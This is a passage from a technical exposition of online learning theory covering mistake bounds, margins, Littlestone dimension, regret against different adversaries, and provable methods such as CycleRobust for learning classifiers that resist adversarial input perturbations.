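Even the smallest neural networks can act as thresholds. A network with one input number and one output multiplies the input by a weight, adds a constant and answers according to the sign of the result. Changing the constant can move the point where the answer changes to anywhere on the line. Daniely, Mehalel and Mossel (2025) point out in *Online Learning of Neural Networks* that, without further assumptions, an adversary can force any number of mistakes on a learner of such networks. The same is true for any larger network that can imitate this one.

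Real computers store weights with finite precision, so the bound for an actual network is finite. A network with a million weights of 16 bits each has 16 million bits to set. It can therefore compute at most 2^16,000,000 different functions, and the halving algorithm makes at most 16 million mistakes. (*On the Optimal Memorization Power of ReLU Neural Networks* (2021) uses the same kind of count to bound the VC dimension of networks, with some extra bits to describe which neurons are connected.)

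This bound is useless in practice. A mail filter that sorted a thousand messages a day could misjudge every one of them for almost 44 years without exceeding it. The bound also doesn't apply to a network trained in the ordinary way, because it assumes a learner that can take a vote among all 2^16,000,000 candidates. The true dimension may be much smaller than 16 million, but we can't determine that by counting bits.

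### Margins

A better bound needs an assumption about the inputs. The usual one is a *margin*, meaning that no input comes too close to the boundary between the labels. This rules out the inputs that the adversary used against thresholds.

Suppose the cut lies between 0 and 1 and no input may be within 0.01 of it. At first, the possible cuts fill an interval of length 1. The adversary can contradict either prediction only if there are possible cuts at least 0.01 away on both sides of the input. The learner predicts the label given by the larger share of the remaining cuts, so its first mistake leaves an interval of length at most 0.49. Four more mistakes reduce this bound to about 0.235, 0.108, 0.044 and then 0.012. The last interval is shorter than the 0.02 the adversary needs, so the learner cannot make a sixth mistake.

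The classic result of this kind concerns the *Perceptron*, an old algorithm that learns a weighted sum. The learner starts with a list of weights w, all zero, and predicts the label of an input x as the sign of the weighted sum w·x. It changes the weights only after a mistake, by adding y times x to w, where y is the true label, +1 or −1 (Mohri and Rostamizadeh, 2013, *Perceptron Mistake Bounds*).

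Let R be the largest length of any input. Suppose there is a list of weights u, of length 1, such that y(u·x) ≥ γ for every example. The number γ is the margin, and geometrically it means that every input is on the correct side of u's boundary and at least γ away from it. The Perceptron then makes at most

(R/γ)² mistakes.

The proof bounds w·u from below and the length of w from above. Each mistake adds y(u·x), which is at least γ, to w·u, so after M mistakes w·u is at least Mγ. Each mistake also adds 2y(w·x) + |x|² to the squared length of w. The first term is zero or negative because the prediction was wrong, and the second is at most R², so after M mistakes the length of w is at most R√M. Since u has length 1, w·u can't exceed the length of w. So Mγ ≤ R√M, and therefore M ≤ (R/γ)².

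If R is 1, a margin of 0.1 gives a bound of 100 mistakes and a margin of 0.01 gives 10,000. The bound doesn't depend on the number of weights, so it is the same for 3,072 pixel values as for three. But the margin γ has to hold for every input the adversary shows, so the adversary can no longer choose examples completely freely.

The Perceptron still has a mistake bound when some examples fall short of the margin γ. Let D be the total amount by which y(u·x) falls short of γ, summed over all examples. *Online Learning with Pairwise Loss Functions* (2013) gives the bound ((R + √(γD))/γ)². With R = 1, γ = 0.1 and D = 10, the learner may make up to 400 mistakes, compared with 100 when D = 0.

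Margins help much less for networks with several layers. Daniely and colleagues studied networks whose neurons output only the sign of their weighted sum. Each neuron in the first layer divides the inputs with a flat boundary, and they first assumed that no input comes within a margin γ of any of these boundaries. The number of mistakes is then finite but can still be enormous. The adversary picks the largest set of points in which any two can be separated by a flat boundary that stays at least γ away from every point in the set. A large enough network can produce any labelling of these points, so the learner may be wrong about each one. The size of this set grows exponentially with the number of input values when γ is small, and at least linearly even when γ = 1/2 and inputs have length at most 1.

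The paper gives two ways out. In the first, the label depends only on k unknown directions in the input space, with k much smaller than the number of input values. The bound is then roughly (1.5/γ)^(k+2), or about 50,000 mistakes for k = 2 and γ = 0.1. In the second, every neuron in every layer has margin γ, and the bound is roughly the logarithm of the number of labels divided by γ^(4L+2), where L is the number of layers. For γ = 0.1 and two layers, the denominator makes this about ten billion, and every further layer multiplies it by 10,000. (Both figures leave out constants and logarithmic factors.)

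Nobody has shown that an adversary can do so much damage when all the margins are large. The lower bound that Daniely and colleagues cite for this case is only of order 1/γ², or the number of input values if that is smaller, and nobody knows whether the exponential dependence on depth is necessary. Current theory therefore gives deep networks no useful guarantee against an arbitrary adversary, but it doesn't rule one out under strong margin conditions.

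### When the labels are arbitrary too

In the agnostic game, the adversary may give any label to any input, and no function in H has to fit all the labels. A mistake bound is then impossible, because the labels could come from coin flips. The learner instead aims for low regret against the best function in H.

Even this is impossible if the adversary sees the prediction before choosing the label. Ben-David and colleagues credit the argument to Cover (1965). Let H contain only two functions, "always 0" and "always 1". An adversary who contradicts every prediction makes the learner wrong in all T rounds. One of the two functions is right in at least half of them, so the regret is at least T/2. A deterministic learner can't avoid this, because the adversary can work out its predictions in advance. The agnostic game therefore lets the learner randomize its predictions and requires the adversary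 to fix the label before seeing the prediction.

Under these rules, Ben-David and colleagues showed that the Littlestone dimension also bounds regret. If d = lit(H) is finite, some learner has expected regret at most √(½ d T ln T), and no learner can guarantee less than √(dT/8). Alon, Ben-Eliezer and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Laws of Large Numbers and Optimal Regret in Online Classification*, removed the logarithm from the upper bound, so the best possible regret is of order √(dT).

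The lower bound uses a Littlestone tree again. The adversary splits the T rounds into d equal blocks. In each block it repeatedly shows one input and labels it by coin flips, so any learner is wrong about half the time. When the block ends, the adversary takes the branch for the more common label. Some function in H gives the majority label in every block. In a block of T/d rounds, that label comes up about √(T/d) more times than half the rounds, up to a constant factor, so over d blocks the function makes about √(dT) fewer mistakes than the learner.

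For the upper bound, the learner combines the predictions of many simulated "experts". Each expert has a list of at most d rounds. It runs the Standard Optimal Algorithm on the assumption that the algorithm errs in exactly those rounds, and reverses the algorithm's prediction in them. One expert always matches the best function in H, because its list contains exactly the rounds in which the algorithm would err if that function supplied the labels. The learner gives every expert a weight, reduces the weight of those that are wrong, and predicts 1 with probability equal to the share of the total weight held by experts that predict 1. With N experts, the regret is at most √(½ T ln N), and N is at most about T^d.

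For 1,024 thresholds, the learner can use the thresholds themselves as experts. Its expected regret over 10,000 rounds is then at most 186, and no learner can guarantee less than 112. The upper bound grows only tenfold when the game is a hundred times longer, so the extra error rate falls from under 2 per cent to under 0.2 per cent. But the guarantee is relative to the best threshold, so if that threshold is wrong in 40 per cent of rounds, the learner will be wrong about as often.

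Thresholds on the real line have no such guarantee. The adversary can use a tree whose depth equals the number of rounds and pick each label by a coin flip. Any learner is then wrong in half the rounds on average, while some threshold is right in all of them.

Label errors do much less damage when they are random. Suppose the adversary chooses the inputs, but the true function supplies the labels and each label is independently flipped with probability at most a quarter. For 1,024 thresholds, a bound from Ben-David and colleagues limits the expected number of wrong predictions, measured against the true labels, to about 52 however long the game lasts, even though the learner may receive thousands of false labels.

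### What the adversary sees before it moves

When the learner makes random choices, it matters what the adversary knows about them. An *oblivious* adversary fixes the whole sequence in advance. An *adaptive* adversary sees all past predictions but not the outcome of the current random choice. Pokutta and Xu (2021), in *Adversaries in Online Learning Revisited*, added the *anticipatory* adversary, which also knows that outcome. They argued that much of the literature uses the word "adversarial" without making clear whether the adversary can anticipate.

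| Adversary | What it knows of the learner's random choices | Expected mistakes it can force, realizable labels | Best possible regret, arbitrary labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oblivious | None | At least lit(H)/2 | Order √(lit(H)·T) |
| Adaptive | Those of past rounds | At least lit(H)/2 | Order √(lit(H)·T) |
| Anticipatory | Those of past rounds and the current one | lit(H) | At least T/2, even for the two constant functions |

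An oblivious adversary, which fixes the sequence in advance, can force an expected number of mistakes equal to half the dimension. It follows a random path down the deepest tree, so any learner has an even chance of being wrong at each step. When the labels are realizable, randomness can therefore reduce the learner's mistakes by at most half. When the labels are realizable except for up to k false ones, the best mistake bound is of the same order for adaptive and oblivious adversaries, according to *Discriminative Feature Feedback with General Teacher Classes* (2025).

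Adaptivity matters more when a learner relies on a random sample of the stream. Alon and colleagues analysed a game in which a sampler decides whether to keep each item and the adversary sees that decision before choosing the next. Suppose the items are numbers and the sampler keeps one in a hundred at random. The adversary shows a higher number after each one kept and a lower number after each one rejected, always staying above all the kept numbers and below all the rejected ones. At the end, a single threshold has the whole sample below it but only 1 per cent of the stream. An oblivious adversary can't do this, because thresholds have finite VC dimension. Alon and colleagues proved that a sample of fixed size can represent a stream of any length against an adaptive adversary exactly when the Littlestone dimension is finite.

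If a network always gives the same answer to the same input, an attacker with a copy of the current network can run it on any candidate input and learn the answer before choosing what to show. This attacker is an anticipatory adversary even if training used random numbers, because the effects of those numbers are already in the copied weights. If the network instead made a fresh random choice after each input arrived, an attacker who knew the weights but couldn't predict that choice would be only adaptive.

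When the labels are realizable, revealing its network does not increase the number of mistakes a deterministic learner makes in the worst case. Littlestone compared the online game with one in which the learner reveals its entire current rule and the opponent returns an input on which the rule is wrong, if there is one. A learner that makes at most M mistakes online submits at most M + 1 rules in this second game, the last of which is correct. Even an attacker who studies every new version of the network can therefore force the Standard Optimal Algorithm to make at most lit(H) mistakes, as long as the learner receives the true label after each attack and updates before the next.

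Adversarial training raises the same issue, because the attack in each step works on the current weights. Pokutta and Xu warned against assuming that any online learning guarantee will carry over to it. They gave a counterexample to a published method in which a randomised learner plays against an opponent who sees its current move. The learner picks one of the pairs (1, 1), (−1, −1) and (2, 1), and the opponent answers with the pair that gives the highest product. The opponent can always reach at least 1, and the published theorem would imply that the average of its answers does nearly as well against all three picks. No single answer can do that, because its products with (1, 1) and (−1, −1) always have opposite signs. The theorem used a regret guarantee that holds only if the opponent can't see the random choice.

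Deterministic algorithms such as gradient descent, which repeatedly moves the weights in the direction that lowers the loss, keep their regret guarantees against an anticipatory adversary. This doesn't contradict Cover's argument, because the guarantees require that the learner can choose from a continuous range and that the loss changes gradually with its choice. Cover's argument is about a learner that must answer 0 or 1 and can't choose a value in between.

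## Why a bound against every sequence covers perturbed inputs

A mistake bound holds for every sequence of inputs that some function in H labels correctly, however the adversary chose them. An attacker who perturbs clean inputs one after another also produces a sequence, so the same bound should apply if the attacker has to play in rounds and the learner is told the correct label after each one. Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2021), in *Adversarially Robust Learning with Unknown Perturbation Sets*, proved that it does in the following game.

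1. A clean example (x, y) comes at random from a distribution D. The attacker sees it, but the learner doesn't.
2. The attacker, who also knows the learner's current predictor h, picks any z in U(x).
3. The learner sees z and answers h(z).
4. The learner receives the label y and may change its predictor.

An attack succeeds if h(z) ≠ y. Suppose the data are robustly realizable, meaning that some function h* in H is correct on every permitted perturbation of every clean example. If an online learner has a mistake bound of M for H, then at most M attacks on it succeed, regardless of the perturbation set, distribution or attacker. For the Standard Optimal Algorithm, M is the Littlestone dimension, lit(H).

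Let z₁, z₂, … be the inputs the attacker shows and y₁, y₂, … the labels the learner receives. Each z_t is a permitted perturbation of a clean example with label y_t, so h*(z_t) = y_t. A single function in H therefore labels the whole sequence correctly. The learner makes at most M mistakes on any such sequence, and every successful attack is a mistake, so at most M attacks succeed.

The proof assumes only that h* is correct everywhere in U. The learner needs no description of U and never receives a clean input. The bound holds even if the attacker switches from faint noise to stickers halfway through, or if the clean examples aren't random. For the spam filter that runs Winnow, the bound of 134 mistakes also covers a spammer who edits old messages instead of writing new ones, as long as every edited spam message still contains one of the five telltale words. In this game, any defence against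 the arbitrary adversary therefore also works against the perturbation adversary.

### The label of a perturbed input

The function h* has to be right on the perturbed inputs, not just the clean ones. Suppose H contains only two thresholds, with cuts at 0 and 1. They disagree only on inputs from 0 up to 1, and the learner can tell which one is true from a single label in that range. An arbitrary adversary who must keep the labels realizable can therefore force only one mistake.

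Suppose there are two clean inputs, −0.01 with label 0 and 0.01 with label 1, which come up at random and equally often. An attacker may move either by up to 0.05. The threshold at 0 classifies both clean inputs correctly, so the clean data are realizable. But the attacker can move both inputs to 0, and under the constant-in-the-ball convention each keeps its original label. The learner then sees the input 0 in every round with an effectively random label, so it is wrong half the time on average, however long the game lasts.

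In this example the perturbation adversary does unlimited damage, while the arbitrary adversary, which must keep the labels realizable, does hardly any. A better learner would not help, because every predictor, whether or not it is in H, has a robust risk of at least 50 per cent here.

An arbitrary adversary who may also choose the labels could show the sequence, so the agnostic game still contains this attack. But low regret doesn't help much here, because both functions in H are also wrong about half the time.

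This problem does not arise under the exact-in-the-ball convention, because the input 0 has the label that the true function c gives it, no matter which clean input it came from. The sequence is therefore realizable whenever c is in H, and the theorem applies without robust realizability. However, c must be the true function on perturbed inputs as well as clean ones.

Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues (2022), in *When are Local Queries Useful for Robust Learning?*, advised choosing the convention to suit the problem. The constant convention may fit data with a wide margin between the labels, while the exact convention may fit data with many inputs near the boundary.

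### Classes with an infinite Littlestone dimension

For thresholds on the real line, the theorem holds but gives no finite bound, because M is infinite. The adversary's attack on these thresholds needs ever finer distinctions, and Gourdeau and colleagues studied attackers who can't make them. An attacker of *precision* τ may show an input z only if the predictor gives the same answer at every point within distance τ of z and the true function gives the other answer at all of them.

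With this restriction, an attacker can force the best learner of thresholds on an interval of length B to make log₂(B/τ) − 1 mistakes, rounded down, but no more. For heights between one and two metres and a precision of one millimetre, this is eight mistakes. For weighted sums in any number of dimensions, the Perceptron makes at most (B/τ)² mistakes, where B is now the length of the longest input.

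The restriction doesn't suit every class. Flipping one relevant bit always changes the label of a parity function, so an attacker whose precision is one bit can't show any input, and the bound holds only because there are no attacks.

### Without feedback or without updates

The theorem also assumes that the learner receives feedback about every successful attack. Montasser and colleagues considered this realistic when people can detect attacks afterwards and the predictor runs on a server or can receive updates. The assumption may fail for the sign reader in a car, which may never receive feedback that it misread a sign.

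Suppose people's heights, rescaled, are spread evenly between 0 and 1, except that nobody is between 0.45 and 0.55. The true cut is 0.5, and an attacker can alter a recorded height by up to 0.03. The data are robustly realizable, and a predictor that cuts at 0.54 makes no mistakes on clean inputs. But the attacker can record anyone between 0.55 and 0.57 as below 0.54, so about 22 attacks succeed for every 1,000 people. A learner could move its cut after each of these mistakes if it got the true labels, but without them it has no reason to, and the number of successful attacks grows without limit.

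The same happens if the learner gets feedback but can't change its predictor. Stopping an online learner's updates after a long run without mistakes doesn't help, because the difficult inputs may come later. Głuch and Urbanke (2021) pointed out in *Adversarial Robustness* that an attacker who can submit anything to a fixed classifier needs to find only one input it misclassifies, and can then submit that input every time.

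### CycleRobust

A fixed predictor can still be robust if the learner makes its mistakes before anyone uses the predictor. The learner needs an *attack oracle*, a procedure that takes a predictor and a labelled example and either returns a permitted perturbation that fools the predictor or certifies that none exists. CycleRobust, an algorithm by Montasser and colleagues, combines such an oracle with any online learner that changes its predictor only after a mistake. It starts with m clean labelled examples and the online learner's initial predictor.

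1. It sends the current predictor and the first example to the oracle.
2. If the oracle finds a perturbation z that fools the predictor, CycleRobust gives the online learner z with the label of the clean example, and the learner updates.
3. It goes on to the next example with the current predictor, and so on to the end of the list.
4. If the predictor changed during this pass, it starts again from the first example. If not, it returns the predictor.

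For example, a learner for the 1,024 thresholds on the numbers from 1 to 1,023 can predict by majority vote among the cuts still possible. It has two training examples, 600 with label 0 and 800 with label 1, and the attacker may change each by up to 50. The vote starts with its cut at 513, which mislabels 600. If the oracle returns 560, the correct cut must be above 560, and the vote moves its cut to 793. The attacker can then lower 800 to 760, which the vote mislabels. That leaves the cuts from 561 to 760, and the vote moves its cut to 661. On the second pass, the oracle finds no errors because 600 can rise only to 650 and 800 can fall only to 750. CycleRobust has called the oracle four times without being given the limit of 50.

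By robust realizability, h* is right on every perturbation that the oracle returns, so an optimal online learner makes at most lit(H) mistakes. Every pass except the last contains at least one mistake, so the procedure ends after at most lit(H) + 1 passes of m oracle calls each.

This shows that the predictor resists all attacks on the training examples, but what about new ones? Let k = lit(H). The final predictor depends only on the examples that caused an update, of which there are at most k. Removing any of the others from the list would not have changed it. Now split the sample into 2k equal blocks. At most k blocks contain an example that caused an update, so there are k blocks that produce the predictor by themselves, and the remaining m/2 examples had no influence on it. If its robust risk were above ε, the chance of its being robustly correct on all m/2 of them would be at most (1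 − ε)^(m/2). There are fewer than 4^k ways to choose k blocks out of 2k, so the probability of ending up with a predictor that bad is at most

4^k · e^(−εm/2).

A sample of order (lit(H) + ln(1/δ))/ε is therefore enough. For 1,024 thresholds and ε = δ = 0.05, the full bound, including a small correction for block sizes, gives 695 examples and therefore at most 7,645 oracle calls. Learning real thresholds without an attacker took only 74 examples.

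Montasser and colleagues also give a method whose required number of examples does not grow with the Littlestone dimension. It runs CycleRobust on many small subsets of the sample and combines the resulting predictors by majority vote. To get the oracle to return every kind of perturbation that matters to these predictors, the method submits an artificial predictor that errs only on a perturbation for which the CycleRobust predictors give a new pattern of answers. The number of examples depends on the VC dimension v and the *dual* VC dimension v*, which is the VC dimension with the roles of inputs and functions exchanged. For many natural classes v* is not much larger than v. However, the method needs an enormous number of oracle calls.

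| Method | What it guarantees | Examples needed (m) | Oracle calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| CycleRobust | Robust risk ε, if robustly realizable | lit(H)/ε | m · lit(H) |
| Majority vote of CycleRobust predictors | The same | v·v*²/ε | lit(H) times an exponential in v²·v*² |
| Weighted vote of experts | Twice the best robust risk in H, plus ε | lit(H)/ε² | m² |
| CycleRobust on every subset of the sample | The best robust risk in H, plus ε | v·v*²/ε² | At least 2^m · lit(H) |

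The table leaves out constants, logarithmic factors and the dependence on δ. In the agnostic case, the learner can either accept twice the best robust risk or make so many calls that the method is impractical for all but tiny samples.

### Oracles for exact labels

An attack oracle checks a perturbed input against the label of the clean one. Under the exact convention, the learner needs a *local equivalence query* instead. It submits a predictor and a training input, and receives either confirmation that the predictor agrees with the true function everywhere in the ball around that input or a point where they disagree. Gourdeau and colleagues showed that the Standard Optimal Algorithm can use these answers much as CycleRobust does. It makes at most m · lit(H) queries and requires only that the true function is in H. For 1,024 thresholds and ε = δ = 0.05, their bound for finite classes gives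 199 examples and at most 1,990 queries.

The learner must be able to query inputs as far from the clean input as the attacker can move it. Suppose the inputs are strings of bits, the only clean input is all zeros, and the attacker may flip three bits. There are two possible labeling rules, and the learner doesn't know which is true. One labels a string 1 exactly when its first three bits are all 1, and the other when its first four are. If the learner can query only strings within two flips of the clean input, every string it can query has label 0 under both rules. But the attacker can set only the first three bits to 1, and the rules disagree on that string. If the two rules are equally likely, any learner has an expected robust risk of at least a half, however many examples and queries it uses.

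At the other extreme, the ball may contain every possible input, so the attacker can turn any clean input into any other. Gourdeau and colleagues noted that this attacker is nearly the same as the arbitrary adversary of online learning. The main remaining difference is that the learner must commit to a whole predictor, while in the online game it only has to classify the next input.

### How adversarial training differs

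Adversarial training has the same basic loop as CycleRobust, but CycleRobust's guarantee relies on two things that adversarial training of neural networks lacks.

The argument requires an online learner with a useful mistake bound and a perfect oracle. A network trained by gradient descent may classify an image correctly and later get it wrong again, with no limit on how often this happens. Montasser and colleagues described a perfect oracle as generally intractable even for simple perturbation sets. Someone also has to build the perturbation set U into the oracle, which is the only reason the learner can work without U.

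According to Montasser and colleagues, nobody had proved by 2021 that adversarially trained predictors would resist future attacks, even attacks by the method used in training. They cited experiments in which common forms of adversarial training failed to provide this resistance. They also admitted that their own methods were perhaps not easy to implement. CycleRobust is therefore better seen as a proof that this kind of loop can work than as a replacement for adversarial training.

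An imperfect attacker still allows a guarantee, but a weaker one. The attacker perturbs fresh examples, and the learner updates its predictor after each mistake and stops once a predictor has survived 108 attacks in a row. Suppose the learner has a mistake bound of 10, so it uses at most 11 predictors, and some function in H is right on everything the attacker produces. A predictor that this attacker fools more than 5 per cent of the time has less than a 0.4 per cent chance of surviving 108 attacks in a row. So with at most 1,188 examples, the learner finds a predictor that this attacker fools at most 5 per cent of the time, with 95 per cent confidence. The guarantee covers only this attacker, and only if its methods don't change. A better attacker might fool the same predictor much more often.

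### The lower bound when the perturbation set is unknown

The arbitrary adversary can force lit(H) mistakes, but the perturbation adversary has fewer choices, so perhaps a better learner could limit it to far fewer successes. Montasser and colleagues proved that there are limits to this improvement when the learner doesn't know U.

Their bound uses the *threshold dimension* of H, written Tdim(H). This is the largest number d for which there are inputs x₁, …, x_d and functions h₁, …, h_d in H such that h_i labels the first i inputs 1 and the rest 0. For every class H there is a distribution on which, whatever the learner does, some perturbation set and attacker achieve at least

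log₂(Tdim(H) − 1)/2

successful attacks, even though the data are robustly realizable. For 1,024 thresholds this is about 5, compared with the upper bound of 10.

The proof uses only two clean inputs, x₁ with label 1 and x_d with label 0, each of which comes up half the time. The learner may know this, but it doesn't know U, which depends on a hidden function h, one of the first d − 1 on the list. The attacker can turn x₁ into any of the d inputs that h labels 1, and x_d into any that h labels 0. To be robust, the learner has to find exactly where h switches from 1 to 0, because an error of even one place makes its robust risk at least a half. The attacker reveals as little as possible by always showing the first input, counting from the clean one, that fools the predictor. If h was picked at random, each attack leaves at least a quarter of the candidates on average. The learner therefore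 needs at least log₄(d − 1) attacks to find h, which equals the bound above.

More clean data would not help, since the learner already knows the clean distribution. The two perturbation sets together contain every input on the list, and a perturbation may be able to turn one clean input into almost any of them, so these sets are very unlike small balls. The result shows that not knowing U can hurt the learner about as much as facing an arbitrary adversary, but not that faint noise can.

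The same bound applies to the number of oracle calls. Since Tdim(H) is at least log₂ lit(H), rounded down, a class with an infinite Littlestone dimension also has an infinite threshold dimension. For any number of oracle calls, there is then a distribution on which that number is too few. If the dimension is finite, CycleRobust works. So when the learner can find out about U only from an attack oracle, it can learn a class robustly exactly when the class is online learnable. For this kind of learner, the perturbation adversary and the arbitrary adversary leave the same classes learnable. (A learner that knows U needs only a finite VC dimension.)

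### The gap between the bounds

For thresholds, the upper and lower bounds differ only by a factor of two. For other classes the gap can be much larger, because the guaranteed lower bound is only of order log log lit(H). If lit(H) is 65,536, the threshold dimension may be as small as 16, and the lower bound guarantees only about two successful attacks, while the upper bound is 65,536. Montasser and colleagues didn't know whether every class forces a number of successful attacks proportional to its Littlestone dimension or whether some other quantity determines the number. They also asked whether extra clean examples help for some classes, and how many attacks succeed when the data are not robustly realizable.

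Montasser included the same lower bound in his thesis two years later, without closing the gap. Ashkezari has since made progress on a related problem, in which the learner knows U is one of a finite number of possibilities. The bounds on mistakes and regret then grow only with the logarithm of that number, so a learner can consider a great many kinds of attack without the bounds growing much. Ashkezari left open what happens if the learner knows nothing about U and has only an oracle, or doesn't always receive the true label.

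### Attackers who show typical errors

The arbitrary adversary does so much damage partly because it picks the least informative errors. Głuch and Urbanke studied a *strong adversary* that can't do this. It may change inputs in any way, but the errors it shows must look like a random sample of the classifier's errors on clean data. Despite its name, this adversary is much more useful to the learner than an arbitrary one.

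For example, suppose a learner of thresholds on the real line sets its cut too high, so that it errs on every input between the true cut and its own. An arbitrary adversary can show it an input just below its cut, and the learner gains almost nothing by correcting that mistake. A strong adversary shows it a random input from the gap between the two cuts. If the learner moves its cut there, the probability of an error falls by half on average. About ten such attacks bring the error from 50 per cent to around 0.1 per cent, even though the Littlestone dimension is infinite. Learning from ordinary random examples is much slower, because at an error rate of 0.1 per cent the learner sees only one mistake in a thousand examples.

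For other classes the learner can't simply move a cut. Given about d random errors of its current predictor, where d is the VC dimension, it can find a function in H that is right on at least half of all the errors. But it doesn't know where to use this function, since it can't tell where the current predictor is wrong. Głuch and Urbanke's algorithm takes a running vote among all the functions found so far and caps the vote, so that early mistakes don't become too hard to overturn. It also sometimes shows the attacker a version of the predictor with some answers reversed. The errors that come back then include inputs the predictor had been getting right, which helps the algorithm keep them right.

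At fixed confidence, the algorithm reaches error ε after on the order of d · log⁹(1/ε) queries, whereas learning from random examples may require on the order of d/ε of them. The reduction is exponential in principle, but ignoring constants and taking logarithms to base 2, log⁹(1/ε) is smaller than 1/ε only when ε is below about 4 × 10⁻¹⁶. Głuch and Urbanke believe the true number of queries is on the order of d · log(1/ε). At an error of 0.1 per cent, that would mean about 10d queries instead of 1,000d examples.

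This result limits the ordinary error rate, not the robust risk, so the final classifier may still have a few errors that an attacker can exploit. Głuch and Urbanke preferred to read it as a first step towards a different defence. If an attacker can't itself learn to reach error ε from so few examples, it can't supply typical errors at every step, because the algorithm would then reach that error with its help. So at some point the attacker's errors must differ from the classifier's ordinary ones, perhaps by clustering in one region, and a defender could try to detect the difference. Głuch and Urbanke did not build such a detector.

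## Robust learning from a random sample, where the arbitrary adversary wins

A learner that can find out about U only from an attack oracle can't learn any class against a perturbation adversary that it couldn't learn against an arbitrary one. If the learner knows U and the clean inputs are a random sample, it can learn more classes against the perturbation adversary. For example, an arbitrary adversary can force a mistake in every round on thresholds on the real line, but learning them robustly takes no more random examples than learning them without an attacker.

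### Thresholds with a fixed radius

Suppose an attacker may move any input by up to γ, and the moved input keeps its label. The data are robustly realizable if some cut c is more than γ above every clean input labelled 0 and at least γ below every clean input labelled 1. As before, the learner puts its cut h halfway between the largest example labelled 0 and the smallest labelled 1. If all its examples have the same label, it always predicts that label.

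Those two examples are more than 2γ apart, so the attacker can't move any training example across h. An attack can therefore succeed only on a clean input that lies between them, and only on one side of c. If h is above c, an input labelled 0 stays below c, and so below h, even after the attacker raises it by γ. The only inputs at risk are those labelled 1 between c and the smallest example labelled 1. These have probability at most ε if the sample contains a number from the strip of probability ε just above c. If h is below c, the same argument works with the directions reversed. The sample again needs a number from each of two strips, so the earlier bound still holds. For ε = δ = 0.05, 74 examples are enough, whatever γ is.

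In the earlier population with nobody between 0.45 and 0.55, an attacker who could alter heights by 0.03 could get about 22 people in every 1,000 misclassified when the cut was at 0.54. With 74 examples, the halfway rule puts the cut between 0.48 and 0.52 about 96 per cent of the time, and the attacker then cannot cause any errors.

An arbitrary adversary could still present any number between h and c. The perturbation adversary can do so only by perturbing a nearby clean input, and such inputs are rare or absent.

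### Fitting every perturbation of the sample

The halfway rule is an example of *robust fitting*, which means choosing a function in H that is right on every permitted perturbation of every training example. In the agnostic case, the learner chooses the function that fails this condition on the fewest training examples. Adversarial training is an attempt at robust fitting with a neural network. But a function that does well on the perturbed sample may still do badly on new perturbed inputs.

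Cullina, Bhagoji and Mittal (2018), in *PAC-learning in the presence of evasion adversaries*, adapted the VC dimension to this problem. They replaced each function h with a corrupted version. On an input x, it gives the same answer as h if h is constant throughout U(x), and otherwise a special answer that always counts as wrong. The *adversarial VC dimension* is the size of the largest set of labelled examples on which these corrupted functions can produce every pattern of right and wrong answers. If it is a finite number a, robust fitting comes within ε of the lowest robust risk in H after on the order of

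(a·log(a/ε) + log(1/δ))/ε²

examples.

For classifiers that divide n-dimensional space with a flat boundary, the ordinary VC dimension is n + 1. Cullina and colleagues proved that the adversarial VC dimension is also n + 1 if U(x) is a bounded ball of one of the usual kinds. It is smaller if the attacker can move inputs without limit in some directions. In a plane, for example, an attacker who can change the vertical coordinate without limit can cross any boundary that isn't vertical, so only vertical boundaries remain useful and the dimension drops from three to two.

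The adversarial VC dimension can also be much larger than the ordinary one. Let the inputs be lists of d integers, and let H contain, for each list, the function that labels that list 1 and all others 0. The VC dimension is 1, because no function labels two lists 1. The attacker may change each number in a list by at most 1. Take d clean inputs, all with label 0, where the i-th input has −1 in position i and 1 everywhere else. Consider a function whose special list y contains only 0s and 1s. The attacker can turn the i-th input into y exactly when y has a 0 in position i, because changing −1 to 1 would exceed the limit. Choosing y therefore produces any pattern of failures on the d inputs, so the adversarial VC dimension is at least d.

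Enlarging U(x) never lowers the robust risk of a given predictor. The adversarial VC dimension measures how many examples robust fitting needs to approach the best robust risk in H, and that number can fall when U(x) grows, even if the best robust risk rises.

### Why the predictor may have to lie outside the class

A large adversarial VC dimension doesn't prove that robust fitting fails. But Montasser's thesis includes a class, from his 2019 work with Hanneke and Srebro, on which robust fitting fails, as does every other *proper* learner (one that always returns a function in H).

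A small version of the class H has 30 clean inputs whose perturbation sets don't overlap. Every function in H labels all 30 inputs 1, but in exactly ten of the perturbation sets it labels a single point 0. These ten points are the function's flaws. There is one function for every choice of ten sets, and no two functions share a flaw. The VC dimension is 1 because no pair of points can receive all four labellings. If both points are flaws of the same function, every function gives them equal labels. Otherwise, no function labels both of them 0.

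The true function is one of these, picked at random, and the clean distribution is uniform over the 20 inputs where it has no flaw. All the labels are 1, so the data are robustly realizable. After ten examples, at least 20 of the 30 inputs are still unseen, and the learner can't tell which of them ever occur. Any function it returns has ten flaws. Even if all ten are in the perturbation sets of unseen inputs, on average at least five of those ten inputs occur. The expected robust risk is therefore at least 5/20, or 25 per cent.

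The same argument works for 3m inputs and m examples, so for any sample size, the learner fails on a large enough version of the class. Montasser combined versions of every size into one class that still has VC dimension 1 but that no proper learner can learn robustly, however many examples it gets.

The predictor that always answers 1 has robust risk zero here, but it isn't in H. A learner can build it by taking a majority vote among any three functions in the small class, because each point is a flaw of at most one of them and the other two answer 1 there.

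Adversarial training is proper in this sense, because it returns a network of the design the trainer chose. The counterexample rules out a general guarantee for robust fitting that relies only on a finite VC dimension. It doesn't show that being proper is why trained networks remain vulnerable, since its flaws are isolated points placed by hand. Montasser concluded that researchers should consider votes among several predictors.

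### Every class of finite VC dimension is robustly learnable

Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro proved in 2019 that such votes are enough for every class of finite VC dimension and every known U, under the constant-in-the-ball convention. If the VC dimension is v and the dual VC dimension is v*, then in the realizable case the learner needs on the order of

(v·v*/ε)·log(v·v*/ε) + (1/ε)·log(1/δ)

examples. The dual dimension is always below 2^(v+1), so the bound can be exponential in v. For flat boundaries v* is of the same order as v, so the bound grows roughly as v². The proof, which Montasser gives in full, constructs the learner in five steps.

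1. **Fit small groups.** The learner takes every group of n training examples, with n of order v, and finds a function in H that is right on all permitted perturbations of the group. This gives a finite pool of candidates.
2. **Make the perturbations finite.** The training examples may have infinitely many perturbations. But the pool is finite, so these perturbations show only finitely many patterns of which candidates are right and which are wrong. The learner keeps one perturbation for each pattern.
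3. **Boost.** Give the kept perturbations any weights. By ordinary VC theory, some n of them are representative enough that every function in H that is right on all n is wrong on less than a third of the total weight. The candidate fitted to the clean examples they came from is such a function. So the pool always contains a candidate with weighted error below a third. *Boosting* repeatedly picks one and then gives more weight to the perturbations it got wrong. After enough rounds, at least 5/9 of the chosen candidates are right on each perturbation.
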